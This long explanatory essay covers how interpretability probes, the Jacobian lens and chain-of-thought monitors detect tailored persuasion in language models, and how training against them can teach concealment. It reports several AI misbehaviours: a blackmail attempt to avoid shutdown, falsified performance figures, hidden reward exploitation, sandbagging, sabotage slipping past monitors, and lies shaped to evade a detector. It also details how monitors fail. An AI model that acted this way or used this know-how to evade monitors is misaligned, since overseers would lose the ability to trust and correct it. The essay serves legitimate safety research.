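Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use wording as a proxy for gender, inferring from hedges that the user is a woman and therefore writing more simply. They base this partly on probes of Llama-3.2-3B, trained on activations averaged over the whole request. The probe for wording reached 0.988 accuracy at layer 5, and the much weaker probe for the name's gender peaked at the same layer.

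Another explanation is that the model responds to the wording itself. Finding both kinds of information in the same layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because every layer contains information about many unrelated things. The paper describes the two kinds as occupying largely orthogonal subspaces. If an estimate of gender made the answers simpler, a woman's name should also have made them somewhat simpler.

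However, the missing effect of names does not settle whether the answers depend on the model's estimate of the user's gender. "Sign off as Mary" identifies the person who will sign the letter, who may not be the user, and Llama encoded the name's gender only weakly. *What gives you away* showed that, in the same model, small changes to a message can shift a probe's estimate of the user's gender. A researcher could test whether the answers depend on this estimate by changing the wording while steering the estimate back to its previous value. Van Koevering and Field instead steered along the wording direction, which produced more hedging in the answers, and incoherent text when the steering was too strong.

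The probing results also need care, because an average over the whole request includes the activations at "maybe" and "we", so a probe can score highly just by detecting those words. Chance accuracy at the lowest layer is therefore odd, since averaged word embeddings there should already reveal how often "maybe" occurs. The paper also reports that copying activations from the direct request into the hedged one changed the model's predictions most in layers 0 to 7. Activations from any differently worded text would change the predictions, so this result does not show that gender played a role.

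In an earlier and harsher example, Hofmann and others (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standardised American English, and asked them to judge the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the texts did not mention race. This shows that dialect can trigger a stereotyped judgement when a model is asked about the speaker, but not that a model makes the same judgement while answering a question about tax.

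Other work has looked at the answers the speakers themselves receive. *It's How You Ask* cites two studies as evidence that models give stereotyped or incorrect answers to people who write in some varieties of English: Deas and others (2023), who also studied African American English, and Fleisig and others (2024), who included Nigerian English. Van Koevering and Field extend this to differences that most readers would hardly notice. These results could all occur whether or not the model had identified the user's race, nationality or gender.

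### Trial and error within one conversation

A model can also tailor its influence by responding to objections. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise inheritance tax, and the model has five arguments for raising it. The model first argues that heirs did nothing to earn the money. The user replies that her parents earned it and already paid tax on it. The model then says the revenue could help schools, and she says the government would waste it. When the model suggests using the revenue to cut taxes on wages, she writes, "I hadn't thought of that." The model spends its next three messages on wages and doesn't mention schools again.

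Another user who asked the same opening question might have liked the argument about schools and never heard about wages. Each user gets a case built around what they find convincing. If swapping the two cases would have made them less persuasive, this is tailored influence. The model followed the same rule with both users: try an argument, drop it if the reply contains an objection, and develop it if the reply shows interest. An observer might say that the model worked out that the first user distrusts the state, but nothing in the rule refers to her attitudes, much as Dennett's chess program had no rule about its queen.

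Trial and error can work almost as well as knowing the user in advance. Suppose each user finds exactly one of five arguments convincing, and each argument is equally likely to be the one. Trying them in turn takes three attempts on average. A profile that doubles the model's chance of choosing correctly the first time, from 20% to 40%, lowers the average only to 2.5. This small saving in a long conversation may be one reason why extra information about users added so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The profile would matter far more if the model could send only one message, because it would double the chance of success.

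Ordinary training for helpfulness probably encourages this behaviour, because repeating an argument that someone has just rejected makes for bad conversation. Training on user feedback could have a stronger effect, since the models of Williams and colleagues learned to exploit users they could identify only from later messages.

It is less clear whether the transcript then counts as the model's representation of the user, though in some respects it does. It records which arguments she resisted, and the model uses that record to generate every new token. If someone deleted her objections, the model would probably repeat the arguments she rejected. By the time she says she hadn't thought of wages, the transcript also shows which of the five arguments works on her, which is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information about her that her opening question did not contain.

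The transcript contains no general conclusion about the user. The fact that she rejected the argument about schools affects what the model says next about inheritance tax, while a conclusion that she distrusts the government would also affect what it says about pensions or vaccines. An auditor could test whether the model has drawn such a conclusion by introducing a second subject and comparing the answer with the one given to a user who had accepted the argument about schools. If the answers differ in a way that fits distrust of government, the model has inferred something general from the conversation. If they do not, the transcript is just a log of a discussion about tax. A product that summarises old conversations can turn such a log into a user model in plain English by storing a note that this person is sceptical of public spending.

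The auditor can at least read the transcript. She could probably train a good probe for "the user has just rejected an argument", but it would fire in almost every disagreement, and whenever a tutor abandoned an explanation that a student had not followed. Comparing only the first answers would reveal nothing, because both users asked the same question and neither had yet responded to an answer.

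### What the Jacobian lens shows

Probes detect only what an auditor has thought to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts without the auditor having to specify them in advance. It translates an activation into the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. The researchers applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

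For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects that are specific to one text. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own output step:

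lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm rescales the result, W_U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

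The researchers use the name J-space for the activations that a model can produce by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. Most of what a model encodes about a concept lies outside this space. To represent a concept, they took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 others. The J-space contained a median of only 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance. But when the model had to name something it had thought of, that small part had much more effect than the rest. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

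To test what a model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

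Another experiment separated these abilities within a single text. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, so an auditor cannot assume that a behaviour depends on a word just because the lens displays it.

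An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to cue-driven tailoring. The model read passages with a particular dialect, register or tone. When it only had to predict the next word, it followed the style, for instance by writing "colour" after a passage with British spelling, but the name of the style appeared in the lens at few positions or none. When it was asked to name the style, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage.

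Automatic tailoring could plausibly bypass the lens in the same way, though these experiments did not test this. If a model chose plainer arguments for a hedging user as automatically as it continues a British text in British spelling, the lens might show nothing about the user. Changes of style are the most likely to bypass the lens this way. Working out which fear would move a particular lonely user seems to take several steps, and performance on tasks of that sort fell most without the J-space. But training may make even complicated behaviour automatic, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour reinforced often enough might no longer show up in the lens.

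The trial-and-error adviser might also need the J-space less because the transcript may already contain the user's objections. Removing the J-space did much less damage to the model's performance on maths problems when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. Having the user's objections in the transcript could help a persuader in the same way, although nobody has tested this either.

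A probe may easily read a concept that the lens misses. Past-tense sentences shifted a linear probe for tense by six standard deviations, even after the researchers removed the probe's J-space component, while the word "past" ranked low on the lens's list. The lens also only has entries for single tokens, so it has none for "susceptible to flattery". Using both tools would cover more than using either alone, but an auditor would still have to think of which concept to probe for.

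### When strategy did surface

The strongest reason to expect the lens to detect a scheming adviser is that it has detected other kinds of scheming. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote false performance figures into a file.

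The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail test, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words. At least in this case, the words in the lens corresponded to something that affected the model's behaviour.

The lens also sometimes revealed hidden goals on unrelated tasks. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers and to hide this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's replies even to neutral questions, such as simple arithmetic, but never for a comparison model without the hidden goal. A standing policy of exploiting gullible users might leave a similar trace.

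However, these are case studies, and they do not show how often a strategy leaves no trace. The blackmail emails made the opportunity nearly explicit, whereas a model that advises people on politics may receive only an ordinary question about tax. The harmful part could also be a preference for certain arguments that training built up over millions of conversations, rather than a plan the model works out each time.

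An auditor would also have to decide which words to look for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a user who mentions taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, apparently unaware of the danger. As the trained assistant read the message, the lens showed "dangerous" and "WARNING". Before assistant training, the words at that point seemed to relate to the user instead. When users mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also appeared more strongly in the trained assistant while it was still reading. A search for descriptions such as "anxious" or "gullible" could therefore miss tailoring if the lens shows only the assistant's intended response, such as "reassure".

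## How training against probes can teach concealment

The failures described so far were accidental, but training against a probe can make it miss tailoring systematically. If a probe shows that a model gives lonely users different political arguments, a developer may want to train the model until the probe stops firing. The model may then have stopped tailoring its arguments, or it may still be tailoring them in a way the probe cannot detect.

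### Two ways to lower the score

Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise

J = E[U] − λ · E[s]

where U is the rating users give an answer, s is a probe's reading for "this answer is tailored", and λ sets the size of the penalty. To keep the numbers simple, let s be either 0 or 1 and λ be 1, and suppose that users rate tailored advice at 1.3 and untailored advice at 1.0.

| What the model does | Rating | Penalty | Total |
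|---|---|---|---|
| Tailors, and the probe detects it | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Gives everyone the same advice | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tailors, and the probe misses it | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

A model that stops tailoring its advice gets the same penalty as one that still tailors it in a way the probe misses. The second model gets higher ratings, because users still like tailored advice. When training preserves a behaviour but makes the detector miss it, the result is called obfuscation. Training doesn't always find the highest total reward, though. It changes the weights in small steps, so a model may end up giving untailored advice because that was easier to reach.

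*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that models can learn to evade a particular monitor while continuing the behaviour it was meant to catch. It connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How a probe enters training

The most direct route is a differentiable penalty. A probe is a formula, so calculus gives the direction in which an activation should move to lower the reading fastest. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight contributed to an error, then adjusts the model's weights to move it that way. For a linear probe, the reading p changes with the activation h according to

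∂p/∂h = p(1 − p) · w

so the penalty always pushes activations directly against the probe's weights w. In the earlier toy example with three entries, subtracting a quarter of w lowers the reading from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe no longer classifies the user as older. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, this leaves 5,119 perpendicular directions that the penalty does not push on directly, and any of them could carry the user's age. The model's behaviour has to change only if it depends on the penalised direction. The dashboard experiments suggest that it may depend on others, because the probes that read best were not the ones that steered best.

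A probe's reading can also be part of the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual update treats each score as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through the probe. Training instead changes which words the model tends to write, and it favours any text that scores well, whether the text is untailored or tailored but phrased in a way the probe misses.

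How training against a probe affects activations depends on which model the probe reads. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the finished text, the trained model can change its reward only by writing something different. If the probe reads the model being trained, weight updates may also shift the activations it reads. A shift that happened to lower the probe's reading would remove the penalty without changing any advice, and nothing in the training would correct it.

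A probe used as a filter acts on data or labels before the model learns from them. The developer might delete flagged conversations, or let the probe influence which of two answers a labeller prefers. This puts no direct pressure on activations, because the model learns only from the resulting data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are tailored and the probe catches 80 of them, with no false alarms. Deleting those 80 reduces the tailored share from 10% to 2.2%, but the probe misses all 20 tailored conversations that remain. Over several rounds, a model could come to specialise in the kinds of tailoring the probe misses, much as the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' study learned subtler tricks that got past a veto.

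Even a probe that isn't used in training can select for concealment if developers keep only the versions of a model that pass it. Suppose that out of 100 candidate versions, 90 tailor detectably, 8 don't tailor, and 2 tailor undetectably. Ten versions pass, and a fifth of those still tailor. This selection is weak compared with gradient-based training. Choosing one of 16 versions conveys at most 4 bits of information about what the developer wants, and it can't produce a form of concealment that no candidate already had. But it is also the hardest kind of pressure to eliminate, because a probe would be pointless if its results never affected any decision.

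### Removing race, gender and age from text representations

An early experiment studied race, gender and age, the kind of attributes an auditor of tailoring would probe for. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small neural networks on tweets. In each network, an encoder turned the tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier used the list to predict the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Neither task inherently depends on the author's demographics, and the researchers balanced the data so that guessing any of the three attributes would be right half the time. Even so, a separate classifier could predict them from the encoder's output better than chance.

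The researchers then tried to remove the attributes, such as the author's race, with a differentiable penalty. During training, a second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The procedure reversed the adversary's gradient before passing it to the encoder, which pushed the encoder to make the attribute harder to predict.

For race and sentiment, this seemed to work. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the finished encoder's output for the same tweets. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

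| Task | Attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the new classifier's advantage over the 50% baseline for race on the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The adversary's own accuracy ended up near chance in all four cases. One likely reason the new classifier did better is that it was trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary was trained on one that changed at every step. The tweets that still revealed the author's race also tended to contain rarer words, whose representations may not have been updated often enough during training to neutralise them.

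Strengthening the adversary helped unevenly. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy for race on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. No setting removed the attributes completely, and Elazar and Goldberg advise checking an adversary's score against a classifier trained afterwards, preferably on unseen data, before trusting it.

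An accuracy of 56% is still low. The race labels were also based on dialect and location, so "race" here largely means a way of writing. More importantly, training did not reward these networks for treating authors differently. The experiment shows that information about a person can survive when the detector used in training finds none, but not that a model will keep using it.

### Training with a lie detector

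To find out whether a behaviour survives training, researchers need a case in which the behaviour is rewarded. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied lying with DolusChat, a dataset they built of about 65,000 examples. In each example, a chatbot's instructions contain several facts, a user asks about at least one of them, and there is a truthful answer and one that the instructions directly contradict. In one case, the instructions for an entertainment app include the fact that a faulty filter recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has, and that usage is up 12%.

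The lie detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which read the activation at the last token. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They imagined cheap labellers who prefer a lie they do not notice, and expensive ones who prefer the truth and review any answer the detector flags. A simulation replaced both groups and gave each kind of answer a reward:

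| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The simulated labeller usually preferred the answer with the higher reward in each pair. It preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the paper reports 5%, but its formula gives 12%. The detector therefore affected training only through the labels.

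Cundy and Gleave trained models on these labels with two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each of the dataset's fixed pairs more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as they used it, first fits a reward model to the preferences. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score better than the group's average. With GRPO, the model can therefore learn kinds of lie that are not in the dataset.

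With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. Lies made up 8% of the model's answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% of answers when it caught only 57%. In the latter case, almost all the lies scored below the detector's threshold. Deception rose above 85% once the true positive rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, there was no such jump, and deception stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

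The rewards alone do not explain the jump. If the detector catches a share d of all lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

A lie's average reward is less than the truthful answer's reward of 1 whenever the detection rate, d, is above one third. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns 0.29, yet the model lied almost every time. It must have moved toward lies that the detector was less likely to catch than those in the dataset. A DPO model is trained on just one fixed pair of answers per prompt, so it has much less opportunity to learn which lies are harder to detect.

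GRPO also penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference model, here a version fine-tuned on the preferred answers. Its objective is

J = R − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities π have moved from the reference model's, π₀. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a larger β pushed deception toward zero, while with β below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, every answer followed the same template, which opened with a cautious phrase about initial reports. When the detector caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

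Models were therefore more likely to be honest with an accurate detector, little exploration during training, and a strong pull toward an honest reference model (a high β). Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% and an additional monitor that is not used for labelling. They are unsure whether the results extend to larger models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, and developers now train reasoning models with ever smaller β.

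The experiment is about lying, and two of these conditions would be harder to meet for tailoring. A person can spot a lie in DolusChat by comparing one answer with one set of instructions, but can't identify tailoring from a single conversation, so a developer would struggle even to measure whether a detector catches 90% of cases. The pull toward a reference model also helps only if that model doesn't tailor its own advice, and most chatbots already adapt to their users.

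The results also don't show that the trained models hid anything in their activations. The detector read the original model's activations to score each answer, not those of the model that wrote it, so the trained models evaded it through what they wrote. Their own activations might still have revealed the lies. Many of the undetected lies also scored higher than truthful answers, which is one of the traces that concealment can leave. The reported detector results don't cover an alarm on a deployed adviser, which would read that adviser's own activations.

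Using probes in training has also had good results, including against sycophancy, which is closer to tailoring. Cundy and Gleave cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a linear probe for it to help choose the best of several candidate answers.

### Probes as rewards against hallucination

The most detailed positive case comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. One probe located factual claims in the model's answer, and another flagged those that were probably false. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and the reward was these grades multiplied by ratings for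 legibility and relevance. The two grading probes always ran on a frozen copy of the original model.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, as measured by a judge model with web search. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led it to write the rest more carefully, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer.

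Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the training had made the probes unreliable. They ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The success rates were essentially the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The monitoring probes, which had never contributed to the reward, also remained useful. On answers with inserted corrections, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of all false claims.

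Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that changing the model's behaviour was much easier than changing its representations. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the reward depended on a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model would have gained nothing by changing its own representations. It could still have learned wording that fools the frozen probes, as the lying models did, but the judge's results suggest that it mostly did not. The check on the reward probes used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might plausibly lead to evasion.

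The two experiments also differ in their incentives. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, an undetected lie earned twice the reward of a truthful answer, whereas Goodfire's reward was not designed to favour hallucinations. If a developer trains an adviser on user ratings, and users prefer advice that flatters their opinions, the incentive to tailor advice is closer to the one in Cundy and Gleave's setup.

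### Whether to keep interpretability out of training

Critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", a phrase that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* attributes to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They want to keep these tools for testing models that have not been trained against them. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the worry that optimising against any such tool eventually degrades it. The post leaves open whether this applies to another of Goodfire's methods, which splits each training update into meaningful components and applies only some of them.

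Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes that simple attempts to backpropagate through a probe teach the model to fool the probe, but argues that the details matter and that developers could use one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a test before release could use tools that need more, such as LatentQA decoders. Goodfire also admits that different tools may share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent the test can be. It describes all these solutions as hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively.

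Much of the disagreement is about whether training against one probe makes other probes less effective. Elazar and Goldberg's results partly support both sides. A new classifier found information that the adversary had missed, so an auditor with her own probe would have caught it. But in every case in the table, the new classifier found less than it would have without the adversary, so training against one probe had made the attribute harder for another to extract.

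The danger probably depends on whether developers keep retraining the probe. A model can evade a frozen probe by slightly changing how it encodes the information, but a new probe of the same kind may still find it. If developers retrain the probe every few hundred steps, the probe adapts to small changes, and training instead favors encodings that are hard for any probe of that kind to read. Retraining makes the probe harder to evade during training, but it may leave less information that auditors can read afterwards.

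Those who would use internals in training under certain conditions can also reply that all training, with or without internals, rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, user ratings alone taught models harmful tailoring. If a probe could prevent that, refusing to use it would have a downside too.

The case for keeping probes out of training seems stronger for tailored influence than for hallucination. Goodfire could verify its results by looking up the facts. Checking for tailoring means comparing answers across many users, which takes a lot of work and can miss effects that are small or limited to small groups. An auditor who already has few ways to detect a behaviour loses more when one of them becomes unreliable. However, none of these experiments involved training against a probe for tailored political advice.

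### Chains of thought

OpenAI found the same problem with chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it answers. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment there by Baker and others (2025), in which a monitor read the chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and training penalised those that revealed a plan to cheat on the task's scoring. The model learned to write chains of thought that avoided triggering the monitor, a result that became known as obfuscated reward hacking. A chain of thought is text, not an activation, but the incentive is the same as in the first table above.

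In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. They recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would keep the text out of the reward if graders are set up correctly, but OpenAI had previously found that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought in some of its training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and mostly agreed with the analysis.

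That ability has declined anyway. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It found that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still treated this poor control as reassuring.

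By September, OpenAI had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card describes the fall in monitorability as "substantial". OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

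Training against a monitor may not have caused the decline, since more capable models may control their text better. Astra also uses a looped architecture, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so may let a model do more computation without writing it down. A detector can therefore lose its value even if developers keep its readings out of the reward. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further.

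OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and it already uses activation probes. They form the first layer of the system that monitors its frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a model needs a safety review to advance to each new stage, and that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. These checks target unauthorised actions by agents, not tailored advice. But if probe readings influence which training runs continue and which models reach the public, the probes exert indirect selection pressure even though no model trains on their output.

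## What a failure of detection would look like

A probe can seem to work when it detects little more than wording. Suppose an auditor's age probe gives the correct result for 98% of the users in her test conversations. She may conclude that the model represents age, but a program that only counts words in those conversations might do just as well.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best possible score from some restricted information, such as how often each word occurs in the text. The ceiling is the best possible score from everything the model received. For a numerical target T, such as the user's age in years, they are

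floor: ρ_O² = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling: ρ_I² = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where O is the restricted information, I is the full input, and Var(T | O) is how much age still varies among users with the same O. Each formula gives the share of the variation in age that the information explains. The probe's own score, R_H², uses the same scale. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

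U_H = (R_H² − ρ_O²) / (ρ_I² − ρ_O²)

Suppose a probe scores 0.6. With a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.7, it recovers 80% of the headroom, which is good evidence that the activations carry information beyond the word counts. With a floor of 0.55 and a ceiling of 0.95, it recovers only 12.5%. A negative value means the probe scores below the floor.

The headroom between the word-count floor and the full-text ceiling can disappear in two ways. If every older user mentions a pension, word counts already identify them, which raises the floor. The ceiling falls if users send only one-line questions, because even the full text then reveals little about their age. In both cases, a probe's score provides almost no evidence about what the model has inferred.

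### The user probes re-examined

Garg applied this to the dashboard probes of Chen and colleagues, using their published conversations. The restricted information was the frequency of single words, word pairs and short character strings, and a linear classifier learned to predict each attribute from these frequencies alone. Since the attributes are categories, accuracy replaces the share of variation explained.

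| Attribute | Text classifier (95% interval) | Published reading probe | Text classifier, user's messages only | Text classifier, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 92% (89–94) | 94% | 91% | 76% |
| Education | 97% (96–98) | 96% | 98% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% (95–98) | 97% | 95% | 90% |

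All four reading probes have accuracies within the text classifier's 95% interval, and all four control probes are less accurate than the classifier. The classifier does about as well with only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. The lower figures in the last column suggest that some of these cues are habits of the model playing the user and have little to do with age or gender.

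For gender, the normalised score is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 before rounding. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate it from these data. The denominator is so small that a difference of one point changes the normalised score a lot (for education it is −0.24), so Garg relies on the raw comparison.

Garg concludes that the accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" that the model internally represents the user's attributes. The role-played conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so a probe could show almost nothing beyond what the wording already revealed. Testing for a user representation would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

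The rise in the reading probe's accuracy with depth shows that information from the conversation reached the token the probe uses, but not that this information goes beyond wording. Before the first layer, that token has the same numbers for every user, so accuracy has to start near chance and rise as the layers bring in information from the conversation.

Garg's method does not test whether a model uses what a probe reads, so it does not address the steering results. The control probes steered best even though they score below the floor. The re-analysis shows only that a probe's high accuracy does not establish that the model has a user representation.

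One of Garg's other cases shows what stronger evidence would look like. Researchers trained probes for truth on statements comparing two numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translation. The probes scored 97%, while a text classifier trained and tested the same way scored 49%, which is chance. An equivalent test for age might involve training a probe on users who mention homework or pensions, then testing it on a user who remembers watching the first Moon landing. A word counter that had never seen "Moon landing" could not use that clue, but a language model could, because it has learned when the landing happened.

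### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed an earlier remedy for the problem that a probe may learn the task by itself. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

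A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two had nearly the same accuracy on parts of speech, but the network could have learned almost any labelling.

Researchers still use the method and adapt it to new confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position in the text, to check that a probe detects more than position. An auditor could likewise shuffle labels among activations from the same turn of a conversation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks, that activations cannot contain the information needed to solve a random labelling.

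Control tasks do not solve Garg's problem for user attributes. An age probe that responds only to the words "homework" and "pension" may fail completely on random labels, which would make it highly selective even though it only counts those words.

### Six ways to miss tailoring

In the cases so far, the probe has been right about the user for uninteresting reasons. A more serious problem for a safeguard is a missed detection, in which the model tailors its advice without triggering the alarm. This can happen in at least six ways.

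| Failure | What the auditor observes | What would reveal the error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribute | The age probe is accurate, but its readings do not predict the answers | Grouping users by other attributes | The model gives lonely users of every age more emotional arguments |
| Wrong class of reader | A linear probe does little better than chance | A nonlinear probe, or a linear probe for a better-chosen concept | A model encodes "agrees with a right-wing claim", not "leans right" |
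| Wrong layer, position or turn | The probe fails, or works only on opening messages | Probes at other layers and positions, tested on later turns | The probe reads the last token at a layer before an emoji's effect arrives there |
| Stale probe | Alarms become rarer after an update to the model | A new probe trained on the updated model | Fine-tuning shifts the direction that encoded the attribute |
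| Cue-driven tailoring | The gender probe works, but steering along its direction does not change the answers | Changing the wording and keeping the person the same | Hedged requests get simpler documents, whoever signs them |
| Concealment | The reading falls during training against the probe, while users rate the answers as highly as before | Differences between answers that persist, and sometimes a new probe | A model learns phrasing that its detector misses |

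Auditors can detect some of these errors. If the answers differ between two groups of users but the probe's readings do not, the answers must depend on something the probe doesn't measure. If a new probe succeeds where the old one failed, the activations still contain the information. In either case, the auditor can conclude that the original null result was misleading, but not which failure caused it.

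Other errors may not show up in the auditor's data. Suppose 30% of users in every age group are lonely, and the model opens with an emotional argument for 80% of lonely users and 20% of the rest. Then 38% of users in every age group get that opening. An auditor who recorded only age would find no difference between age groups in the probe's readings or in the answers. The remaining variation would look like the model's ordinary randomness.

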